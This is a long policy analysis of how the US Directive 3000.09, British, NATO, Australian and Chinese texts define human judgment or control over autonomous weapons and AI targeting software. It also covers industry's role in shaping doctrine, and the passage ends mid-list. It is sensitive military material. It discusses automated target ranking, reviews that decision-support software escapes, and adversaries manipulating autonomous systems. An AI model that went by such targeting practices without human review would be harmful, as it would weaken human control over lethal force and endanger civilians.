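Before development, the three officials would check that the munition stops seeking a target after two hours and that the plan for using it allows for events such as a bus stopping beside the radar. Before fielding, they would want results from tests with decoys and jamming, and operators who know what the munition fails to recognize. If the Army then wanted to use it against supply trucks, or in a city when the officials had approved it for open desert, it would probably have to start the review again. If a war began before the review was finished, the Army could request the waiver.

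The third system is a program at headquarters that ranks 300 vehicles by their value as targets. A duty officer has an hour to approve or reject them all, or 12 seconds each. The program may influence more attacks than the gun and the munition together, but the directive does not apply to it because it is not a weapon system.

The directive does cover software that performs the same task inside a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons may cue targets to operators and rank the ones that operators have selected, and the department requires testing and a readily understandable interface for those functions. These rules do not cover the same code on a headquarters server. Despite the 12 seconds, the department would still classify the weapons that carry out the attacks as semi-autonomous, because a person selected each target.

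### What all-domain operations include and the directive leaves out

The department excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines from the directive, along with systems that are not weapons. The directive therefore does not cover most of the strike on the destroyer in the strait. It excludes the cyber action against the ship's air defences, however automated, as well as the satellite, the unarmed drone and any program that labels ships in their images. It covers the missile but requires no senior review, because an officer has chosen the target. Software could decide which ship to watch, identify it as hostile and disable its defences without the three officials reviewing any part of the operation. Other rules, including the law of armed conflict, would still apply, but only the Air Force's doctrine, the least binding of them, deals with how people should use a machine's recommendation.

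All-domain command and control depends on the excluded software. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Maven Smart System, which is software for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS describes Maven as effectively the backbone of CJADC2. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is developing AI agents for the same kind of work, a project it announced in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

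CSIS wants the department to redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software that commands munitions. The paper also states that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but this is broader than the proposed definition. A program that ranks vehicles for a duty officer can lead to a kill, but the definition would still exclude it because a human intervenes before anyone fires. To cover decision support, the department would need a separate category with its own standard for how people review the software's recommendations.

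### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department must also review the directive every year to keep up with what AI can do.

The memorandum gives the department two aims that may conflict. It must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it must make sure that the AI it adopts is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. (Another provision limits what vendors can do to systems in military use, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects with the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.)

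Trump did not order the department to keep or drop the standard of appropriate human judgment. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if no one had to approve an attack first. The White House does define the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which supports the view that a machine can't hold a commander's authority, but that definition doesn't prevent a machine from choosing targets.

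In a new text, the list of exemptions may matter more than the judgment standard. The department could keep the standard word for word and still change which weapons it exempts from senior review. For example, if it extended the exemption for operator-supervised weapons from defence to attack, a loitering munition whose operator could call it off would no longer need that review.

It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still dated the directive 25 January 2023 and showed no later changes. The department could have finished an update since then without publishing it. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so part of the new policy may stay secret in any case.

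### What Congress has asked for

The law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver, so a Deputy Secretary who waives the review for an urgent need must expect questions from Congress. But this requirement does not give Congress a veto, and the weapon may be in use by the time the committees hear of it.

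A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger US troops, allies and civilians. He asked six questions, in substance these:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that follows from the recommendations of decision-support systems?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
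- How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate these systems to cause such incidents?
- What safeguards protect civilians in the countries that host US forces?
- Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it?
- Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons and from decision-support systems?

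Gallego thus included the targeting software that the directive leaves out. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after he wrote, and before the deadline, NOTUS reported that he had not heard back from Hegseth's office.

Senators have also tried to require human judgment by law through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Their version would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second ban would matter most for all-domain operations because it covers planning, so it would apply to the program that ranks vehicles as well as the weapons that hit them. A law would also be harder to undo than a directive. But NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, so it has the same weakness as the standard it borrows.

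Other clauses would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), from the Arms Control Association's July issue, reports the committee's approval. Committee approval does not make the clauses law, and House and Senate negotiators often rewrite or drop such clauses, so the final act may differ.

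### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, led by a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up a component command for it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, has been setting up a separate body with nearly the same name. Joint Base San Antonio describes that body as a command that will itself employ autonomous systems in the region.

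The national command seems meant mainly to get equipment to troops faster. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. The department's existing office for this work, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for fiscal 2027 at roughly $54 billion.

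*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that gives the timetable for the new command. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, was to send guidance to the joint force by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of the year, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't provide it.

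Vincent's reports on the announcement and the memo mention neither writing doctrine nor deciding when autonomous weapons may fire as tasks for this command. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems with industry and to "deliver persistent combat power". The last phrase could mean supplying other commands with drones or leading drones in battle.

The directive suggests how the department might divide the work. It makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for joint doctrine on autonomous weapons. The services and US Special Operations Command, a combatant command that also buys equipment, write doctrine for their own weapons and submit those weapons for the senior review. If the department follows that model, the new command would write doctrine for the weapons it buys, but three officials outside the command would still have to approve the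 autonomous ones. Because one commander would control both purchasing and operations, their review would be one of the few points at which someone without a stake in the weapon could refuse it.

### Faster rules or more caution

Jamming is the first practical reason to move quickly. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, and CSIS points out that they become useless when an enemy jams it. A typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine also takes three to six people, and drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. An army that wants to use thousands of drones at once has to give more of the work to software. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States can't catch up by deliberating. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new policy may be out of date within six months.

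The evidence about Russia is not clear enough to support that argument. CSIS writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. CSIS recommends experimenting with autonomy in US training and exercises, which the fielding review does not restrict.

The rule that substantial changes need a new review is a more serious obstacle. Suppose engineers improve a munition's target recognition every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. If every improvement needed six signatures (three before development and three before fielding), the munition would always be out of date. Officials can avoid this by approving a broad range of changes at the start. But the broader the range, the more unwritten software they are approving, and the more the weapon's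 safety depends on testing after each update.

Gallego's argument for caution concerns military power as well as civilian lives. An enemy who understood a hastily fielded weapon could trick it into killing civilians in a country that hosts US forces. If that country then closed its bases, the United States would lose far more than it gained by fielding the weapon a few months early. Tests against a clever opponent are the best protection from such tricks, but they are also an obvious thing to cut when a deadline is near.

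Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive's 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. On that view, keeping the present rules would not be cautious enough.

Horowitz, who led the last revision, told NOTUS that he is less concerned about an update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. His argument is reasonable for failures that hurt the force itself, since no commander wants a munition that hits its own crew, but it is weaker for mistakes that harm civilians, because the unit that fired may never learn what it hit. He too thinks Congress should legislate to keep humans central to decisions on the use of force.

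Commentators agree more about the scope of the rules than about speed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. An article from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, calls the directive necessary but too narrow for recent AI. CSIS, which wants the military to move faster, also wants the rules to cover the software that selects targets. That would send more systems to the same few officials and slow reviews, unless the department gave those officials more staff or created a lighter review for some of the software.

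## How British, NATO, Australian and Chinese doctrine divide the same decisions

Britain applies the same rules to weapons and to the software that picks their targets, which is close to what CSIS wants for the United States. The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers programs that recognize objects in surveillance images, propose courses of action or divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed units. In Britain, JSP 936 would cover the program that ranks 300 vehicles for a duty officer, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

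NATO, Australia and China have published less detail. Some of their texts are orders to officials, while others are statements of intent or papers for diplomats, so similar wording can carry very different weight.

### What Britain lets a machine decide

In 2017 the British government said that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and had no plans to develop them. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a UK Ministry of Defence note on future concepts, includes this statement but also acknowledges that systems such as Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, are "very highly automated". The government's denial depended on a strict definition of autonomy. The ministry wrote that, in legal and ethical debates, the word arguably applies only to sentient beings. Under the US definition, a Phalanx that selects and shoots at missiles while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon,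 so the two countries could classify the same gun differently.

The UK Ministry of Defence has since relied more on a condition than on a definition. Its *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) does not rule out using AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

The 2018 note gives the fuller account of how people and machines might divide the work. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence expected machines to dominate fighting in simple areas that contain only combatants. It expected people to still lead an assault in a city, where a soldier may have to tell a fighter from a child who has picked up a gun. The commander decides how much to automate by weighing speed and precision against risk, and humans remain responsible for judging that risk.

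The ministry calls this adjustment mission command for an age of AI. The U.S. Air Force uses "mission command" to describe a relationship of trust between people, and the British use extends the term well beyond that. A drone on a higher automation setting does more before anyone checks on it, but it cannot object that an order has stopped making sense, as a lieutenant with more freedom still can.

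The idea had a practical basis. In British trials in 2016, operators could handle four or five uncrewed systems at once if none needed close attention. An operator who had to fly one aircraft through difficult terrain ignored the rest, intentionally or not. If one person is to supervise dozens of machines, most of them will have to run themselves most of the time.

The ministry also saw a danger in software that only gives advice. AI might filter information until the operator, much like the duty officer with 300 vehicles, has only one rational option left, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision".

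### How binding the British rules are

A concept note is meant to shape future forces, and officers do not have to follow it. JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, includes binding requirements. Its first part is a directive that uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice.

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement suited to the context. For every agreed use of a system, ministry staff must set out where that involvement takes place and who is accountable, and review both if the use changes. They must also analyse how the system divides functions between people and AI, to make sure that humans stay in control of its effects and accountable for them. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds,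 the forces must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

None of this requires a person in the loop for every attack. People can be involved at any point in a system's life, and the ministry accepts limits on place, time or function as ways to contain a machine's behaviour. A British commander who confined a munition to one square of desert for two hours could argue that this was appropriate human involvement in that context.

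Where AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information and where they come from, so that they understand how far the AI may sway the decision. This requirement would help a hurried duty officer most, because a second source would let the officer catch a wrong label. But since it is a "should", a project team that is short of time can skip it and still comply with every "must".

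The ministry also softens the compulsory parts of JSP 936. It describes the document as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it was published. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. They may tailor requirements that don't suit their system if they assess the extra risk.

The British Ministry of Defence bases approval on its rating of the ethical risk of each use of AI, taking existing safeguards into account, whereas the US senior review depends on a weapon's category. Projects with the highest rating go to the department's Second Permanent Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", meaning physical force.

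The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. A British programme manager therefore has to make the case each time, while an American one can read in the directive that a base-defence gun is exempt. The British approach takes longer, but no weapon escapes scrutiny because of its category. Its weakness is that a team rating its own project has a reason to call the risk moderate, since moderate and minor risks stay within its own part of the ministry.

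### When British forces lose their links

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), a concept note for the years to about 2030, puts people "at the heart" of command. It cites their judgement, the need to stay within ethical boundaries, and their ability to carry on when technology fails. The ministry expects software to take over some staff work, but wants a person to keep "overall control and accountability". It considers a legal outcome that leaves military decisions to autonomous systems alone both unlikely and unwanted.

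The word "overall" is vague, so a commander who approved the plan and the rules of engagement might count as having overall control of an attack that nobody approved individually.

The ministry also wants a "digital targeting web" to link any sensor to any shooter, with AI helping to identify targets. The similar American goal has lost support, but the British design at least links "deciders" as well.

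If communications fail, the ministry wants commanders who know the local situation to make decisions close to the action. It calls for smaller, more scattered headquarters and for command methods that work when data arrives intermittently. Forces should practise these methods regularly.

In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence argued that the more a force trusts its AI, the less connection it needs to keep control. It gave the example of a surveillance machine that goes to a set area, reports enemy units, and otherwise stays silent apart from a health check every three days. The ministry was more willing then to give the machine more freedom when a link broke, whereas in 2025 it gave more authority to people nearby.

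Neither note settles what an armed machine should do when it loses contact. JSP 936 requires designers to analyse reasonable failure modes and reduce their effects where possible. That ought to cover a lost link, but JSP 936 leaves the answer to each project. The US directive is clearer because it states when a weapon must break off an engagement.

### NATO's concept and principles

NATO's member states approved the Alliance Concept for Multi-Domain Operations on 19 May 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2024), the headquarters that develops the alliance's future methods, describes this as a move away from an approach centred on the military services. NATO's definition of multi-domain operations, as reproduced by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air and space power, covers military activities in all domains "synchronized with non-military activities". These include the activities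 of civilian ministries, companies and others whom a commander cannot command. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that the military may have very little control over such partners and that commanders will have to win their cooperation.

NATO's command arrangements have not kept up with its concept of multi-domain operations. Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2023) says that current methods do not fully support such operations. According to the British note, NATO's work on cross-domain command was still in draft in May 2025.

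NATO deals with machines mainly in its six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in October 2021. Under the second, NATO and its members commit themselves to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". The wording resembles the standard in the US directive, except that "human" describes the responsibility rather than the judgment. Read literally, the principle allows a machine to exercise the judgment as long as a person answers for the result. The allies probably did not intend that, but the wording gives a lawyer little basis for objecting to it.

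NATO's six AI principles are political commitments that each ally has to turn into its own rules. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six and set the goal of growing interoperability "between all AI systems throughout the Alliance". NATO also wants common standards, testing and review processes. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard, and NATO intends to apply the principles to autonomous systems partly through this board. Certification could save allies from testing each other's software from scratch, but it would not determine whether a target that the software finds is lawful.

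### One targeting process with several rulebooks

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires targeting to comply with international law and with the rules of engagement and target sets that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, has approved. The national laws of the host country and of the countries that supply the troops also apply. An ally can therefore agree to the common process and still be unable to strike a particular target.

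The 2021 edition drops the term "red card holder", the usual name for an officer who can refuse a target on a nation's behalf. It also drops references to "vetting", which NATO describes as a national responsibility. Nations can still refuse targets, since their own laws still bind their forces.

Several allies recorded reservations, and some of these matter more for a shared targeting system than any wording about AI. The United States defines a target more narrowly than NATO does, and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting. Germany called NATO's explanation of dual-use facilities, which have both civilian and military uses, legally incorrect. The United States rejected NATO's text on these facilities because it feared that an enemy could protect a command post by placing it in a building that kept some of its original protected function.

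The sharpest disagreement was over what forces should presume when they are unsure whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action. Under the NATO text, they are to presume that it is not. In 2021 the United States replied that customary law contains no such presumption. The Pentagon narrowed the gap in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

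When one country uses another's software, such differences can go unnoticed. Suppose an American program labels a warehouse "valid target" because trucks have delivered ammunition there. The label combines a finding of fact (the deliveries) with a legal view (that they make the whole warehouse a target). A German officer might accept the finding but want to examine the legal view, and can't separate the two if the screen shows only the label.

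### Australia's missing standard

Australia's defence department published a policy on AI in March 2026. It requires AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have controls in proportion to the risk. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, argues that published Australian doctrine still does not state what standard a commander has to meet when AI recommends the target, an ally owns the software and there are only seconds to decide. That is one writer's reading of the public texts, and classified or draft guidance may contain more.

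In air operations, Australian doctrine handles lost communications much as US doctrine does, with centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. Suppose two F-35A fighters lose contact with headquarters on the way to a planned strike on a hardened site. The pilots check their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, then decide whether to continue. After release, the missile adjusts its route and aim point by itself. People still make the main decisions, but this case is easy because headquarters chose the target before the link failed.

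Human and machine decisions are harder to separate when a surveillance aircraft redirects its own sensors as a group of enemy ships scatters. A mission commander still decides whether to ask for a strike, but the software's choice of where to point the sensors has already determined which ships the commander knows most about.

### What China has published

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps its operational regulations secret, so outsiders can't quote a Chinese counterpart to JSP 936. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces, issued a trial outline for joint operations. State media announced it without publishing the text.

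China's public official texts discuss command only in general terms. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers describe "intelligentized" warfare as a stage in which AI gives the advantage that networks and precision weapons gave before.

Chinese diplomats have been more specific about human control. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons with AI to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can develop through learning beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable,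 very few will meet the definition. A munition that shuts itself down after two hours, for example, would not meet it. Both papers set out China's negotiating position and give PLA officers no instructions.

Most of what foreigners know about "multi-domain precision warfare" comes from the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, which describe it as a core operational concept that the PLA began to discuss in 2021. According to the reports, the PLA would use networks, big data and AI to find weak points in the US military system, then strike them with forces from several domains. This American account of a Chinese aim does not establish who would approve the strikes.

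Individual officers have gone further than the government. Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, wrote of a battlefield "singularity" at which human thought can no longer keep pace with machines. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought his and similar writings to Western readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). These writings show what PLA officers may discuss in print, but they are not orders. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that other Chinese military writers doubt AI is reliable enough for such a role.

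Foreign analysts often fill the gap by inference. The PLA's own press complains that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make decisions, so the PLA may trust software over junior commanders. However, the party makes commanders share authority with political commissars, and it may be just as reluctant to give that authority to a machine. Both inferences are reasonable, and the public texts do not show which is correct. They also contain no rule for what a Chinese unit, or its drones, may do after losing contact.

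### The wording side by side

| Text | Date | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the department, for weapons only |
| British policy on AI | June 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy |
| JSP 936 | November 2024 | "Meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement | Binds the ministry where it uses "must", with room for tailoring |
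| British concept note on command | September 2025 | A person keeps "overall control and accountability" | Guides development, not conduct |
| NATO's AI principles | October 2021, kept in July 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Political commitment |
| Australian policy on AI | March 2026 | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Departmental policy |
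| Chinese paper for UN talks | 2022 | Acceptable autonomous weapons always stay under human control | Diplomatic position |

### A target nominated by an ally's machine

The Cove describes a good test case for these phrases. An ally's program recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's analysts, whom nobody in the room has met, have studied the pattern of life around the target for sixteen hours. An Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. The officer asks the adviser whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

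On the wording alone, an American, a British and an Australian officer deciding whether to authorize the strike could all behave in the same way. Each must follow the law of armed conflict and national rules of engagement, and each may refuse. The American could glance at the score, approve the strike and still claim an "appropriate" level of judgment. The British officer could do the same and argue that brief involvement suited the context. The Australian has no published standard to breach. NATO's principle adds that someone must be responsible, but the officer who authorizes the strike already is.

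British rules would apply earlier, before the program came into use. Each major defence organization in Britain must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When British forces use an ally's AI, that officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the UK Ministry of Defence also requires a statement of ethical assurance. If the ally won't reveal how its program works, it could be impossible to meet these requirements. The British officer meant to receive the program's recommendation might then never get it, or might get it with a warning about the program's known errors.

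This duty could be missed if an ally radios only coordinates and a description, because the British officer may not know that AI produced them. The duty covers foreign AI "and/or related data", and the ministry recognizes that allies may share the outputs of AI as well as the program itself. But the rule works only if the ally labels what it sends. JSP 936 requires labels on products that AI helped to make, but it binds the British ministry and not its allies.

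National views of the law could also lead the three to different decisions. If the target is a truck beside a school, and nobody is sure whether it carries rockets or school furniture, the decision to strike may depend on how each country treats doubt. That difference existed before AI, but a confidence score of 0.94 can hide it because it doesn't show whether the remaining doubt is about the truck's identity or its use.

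The article on The Cove proposes procedures that would change conduct more directly. One is a script of five questions for the legal adviser, who would have about six seconds for each. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". If an officer had to answer yes before approving, a recommendation that rested only on the ally's program would fail. Another would require a second person's authority for some strikes, such as when an ally supplied the recommendation. Both would take time, and a missile launcher could drive away in the meantime. They are suggestions for units to try, and no Australian commander has to use them.

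If the radio link to the ally's analysts fails during the 90 seconds, the officer can no longer ask how they identified the target. None of the phrases in the table requires a recommendation to expire if nobody has checked it. With a human in the loop, no strike happens unless the officer approves it. But an officer with conditions-based authority may gain the power to strike just when the analysts who could explain the target become unreachable.

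According to The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool. The article gives no figures for this, but it is plausible. Officers may answer quickly if the screen shows only a score and an "approve" button, and be more likely to check the recommendation if it shows the images, their age and the evidence against it. The screen's designers may therefore influence the decision more than the officials who chose between "judgment", "involvement" and "control".

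## How companies take part in shaping doctrine

Company employees often design targeting screens and decide what planning tools will recommend. Companies also take part earlier, while officers are still working out how a force should fight. They host wargames or join the military's, supply systems for exercises, build the interfaces through which systems exchange data, publish proposals for new doctrine, and write terms that limit how customers may use their products.

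Companies' participation is easier to document than their influence on doctrine. A company's website is good evidence of the wargames it held and what its executives wanted, but poor evidence that their ideas worked or led any officer to rewrite a manual.

### Lockheed Martin's wargames

Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, began hosting tabletop exercises on multi-domain planning in 2016. Participants talk through a scenario and choose their moves without deploying forces. The company worked with customers, academics and other firms on ways to plan operations in several domains at once instead of one after another.

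According to independent reporting by C4ISRNET, Lockheed held one of these wargames in April 2017 to help inform an Air Force team studying multi-domain command and control. It planned a second game for that autumn, with hundreds of targets and serving Air Force operators. A Lockheed manager said the company also used the games to examine concepts of operation, which describe how a force would use a system. Officers may later draw on these concepts when they write doctrine. The reporting does not establish what the Air Force team took from the games.

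Lockheed was also developing products for the same problem. That year it showed reporters software that picks out important targets on a radar map and software that recommends to a commander what to use against a target. One of its directors wanted machines to exchange data, handle "the routine planning, tactical decision-making", and then make recommendations to the operator. There is nothing improper in this, since a supplier has to understand its customer's problem, but a game about the speed of planning is more likely to end with a call for planning software than for more staff officers.

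Hammond (2018), a Lockheed vice president, drew roughly that conclusion in *Helping Define the Roadmap for Multi-Domain Operations*. He wrote that the games had revealed significant opportunities to improve workflow, products and tools, and that the company was working to cut planning time from hours or days to "a matter of moments". He gave no figures comparing the quality of the faster and slower plans.

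In 2019 Lockheed Martin wrote that the "human in the loop" must become the "human on the loop", so that commanders could oversee events and decide faster. The company was writing about command in general and did not specify whether this included firing weapons. A human is also "on the loop" when software reroutes a tanker aircraft unless someone objects, a use that would worry few people.

Two years later, Lockheed sponsored Breaking Defense's *Joint All-Domain Operations*, an interview with Stephanie Hill, one of its executive vice presidents. Hill said that trust was paramount as decisions were already starting to move from operators in the loop to operators on the loop. She also said that industry's willingness to invest reflects the military's willingness to "collaborate on concepts of operation". Companies rarely say so directly that they want to help decide how forces will use their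 products.

However, the Defense Department's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, already covered weapons that a person supervises. Lockheed therefore did not invent the idea, and a later manual that describes a human on the loop is not evidence of the company's influence.

### Systems for exercises

Exercises let a company show its equipment to the people who might use it. Lockheed Martin's *How Experimentation Can Speed Joint All-Domain Operations (JADO)* (2021) describes the company's part in Northern Edge 2021, a large exercise led by Pacific Air Forces. Lockheed connected Army, Navy and Marine Corps systems for a mission that combined attack and defence. It also demonstrated a way to send new targets to cruise missiles on pallets inside cargo aircraft in flight. The work built on a software version of the Navy's Aegis combat system, which the company had taken to exercises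 in 2019 and 2020.

A Lockheed manager said that the team wanted to show troops the "before problem" and a proposed "after solution". A demonstration of this kind can establish that two systems exchange data, but not that the people who receive the data choose better targets. For example, the new link makes it possible to change a cruise missile's target shortly before launch, but someone must still have the authority to order the change and enough time to check the new target. Lockheed does not say who filled this role at Northern Edge.

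According to Lockheed, companies at such exercises install and test systems in days or even hours, whereas large programmes take months or years. Hill also spoke of "leave-behind capabilities", equipment that stays with the troops afterwards. This equipment could affect doctrine if a unit gets used to it and writes its own procedures, which doctrine writers later record as good practice. This is an inference, and Lockheed does not claim that it happened after Northern Edge.

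For equipment left behind, US rules require the senior review for most autonomous weapons but not for programs that recommend targets. A unit could start using such a program in an exercise and keep using it in a real operation without the three senior officials considering it, although other checks, such as those on cybersecurity, would still apply.

### Interface standards

An interface standard fixes the format in which systems exchange data. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating CJADC2 “Interoperability” Factory* (2025) describes software that the company developed with its own money to translate between formats. Ron Fehlen, a vice president, said that most US defence systems use about a dozen different languages. The first demonstration connected a standard for aircraft mission systems with a variant of Link 16, a data link that US forces and their allies use. To help decide which translators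 to build first, Lockheed used an industry working group's list of the most common ones.

Other companies wanted a similar role. In 2017 a Raytheon executive told C4ISRNET that the firm hoped to work on the "foundational layer" that lets the services' systems operate together, much as one app store carries apps from many developers.

Translating data between formats could unintentionally affect a human decision. Suppose a sensor reports "probable destroyer, 70 percent, image 40 minutes old", but the receiving format has room only for a position and the word "hostile". The officer who approves the strike would not see the confidence estimate or the image's age. Lockheed reports no such loss, and a careful engineer would try to prevent it. But officers can't follow a doctrine that tells them to check an image's age unless the data standard transmits it, and doctrine writers may have no say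 in that standard.

In the same 2025 announcement, Fehlen said that "humans are always in the loop" and have the final say in "refining, assessing and validating a solution". The passage covers AI tools for writing software as well as for running operations, so the "solution" could equally be a piece of translation software or a plan of attack. His statement may therefore not be a retreat from the company's 2019 position, although it sounds like one.

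Lockheed also wants AI agents that can "orchestrate thousands of entities in real time". If 1,000 drones each needed one decision an hour, a single person would have 3.6 seconds per decision. At that scale, people could have the final say over a plan, but hardly over what each drone does.

### The Doctrine 2035 wargame

Companies took a more direct part in shaping doctrine in April 2026, when the LeMay Center, which writes the Air Force's doctrine, invited them to a three-day wargame. The centre's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow’s Doctrine* describes the event, part of a project on the doctrine the service will need in 2035. Military personnel, technologists from industry and academics took part. The organizers kept the wargame unclassified so that more outsiders could attend.

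The game followed six months of research on five areas of technology: AI and automation, advanced materials, biotechnology and neuroscience, robotics, and quantum science. Teams started with a limited budget and chose which technologies to fund. Their investments unlocked capabilities, which they built into a force and used in a turn-based scenario. The scenarios covered information operations, air superiority, long-range strike, defence of the US homeland, and supply under attack. In the supply scenario, teams set out their defences, then jumped forward in time to see the results.

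Players kept returning to what commanders can delegate to machines and what must remain human judgment. They also discussed who controls airspace shared by several services and autonomous aircraft, who may approve a strike, and how mission command changes if AI speeds up decisions more than command structures can handle. In the strike scenarios, they had to consider delegated authority for units that had lost contact, which is the situation conditions-based authorities are meant for.

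The LeMay Center has not published the players' answers to these questions. It reports one general lesson, that a force can assemble a powerful strike package and still fail if it neglects detection, base defence or supply. It also concludes that doctrine must be specific about authorities and decision processes, because ambiguity leads to paralysis when an enemy deliberately creates uncertainty. The Air Force's 2025 doctrine does not meet that standard, because it leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined.

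The centre wanted industry at the sessions to explain what forces can deploy, what works at scale and what "fails quietly". Companies also brought their technology to some sessions. But the centre's account doesn't name the companies or describe what they argued for.

Whoever set the game's assumptions had considerable influence over the answers. If funding a technology unlocks a capability, the designers must decide how well it works. If they assume that an autonomous drone identifies ships correctly 99 percent of the time, players will see little reason to keep a person at the firing step. If they assume 80 percent, and that the drone sometimes attacks friendly ships, most players will want a person there. The public account does not show who set such values or whether companies supplied them.

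### Scale AI's proposals

Scale AI, which sells AI software and data services to the US military, has proposed changes to doctrine in writing. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that the military risks adding new technology to an outdated way of fighting. "Agentic" AI can carry out a series of tasks toward a goal instead of only answering questions. The company makes four proposals:

- The Joint Staff should publish a joint concept for war with AI, which explains how commanders, staffs, AI agents and older equipment work together, while units continue their own experiments.
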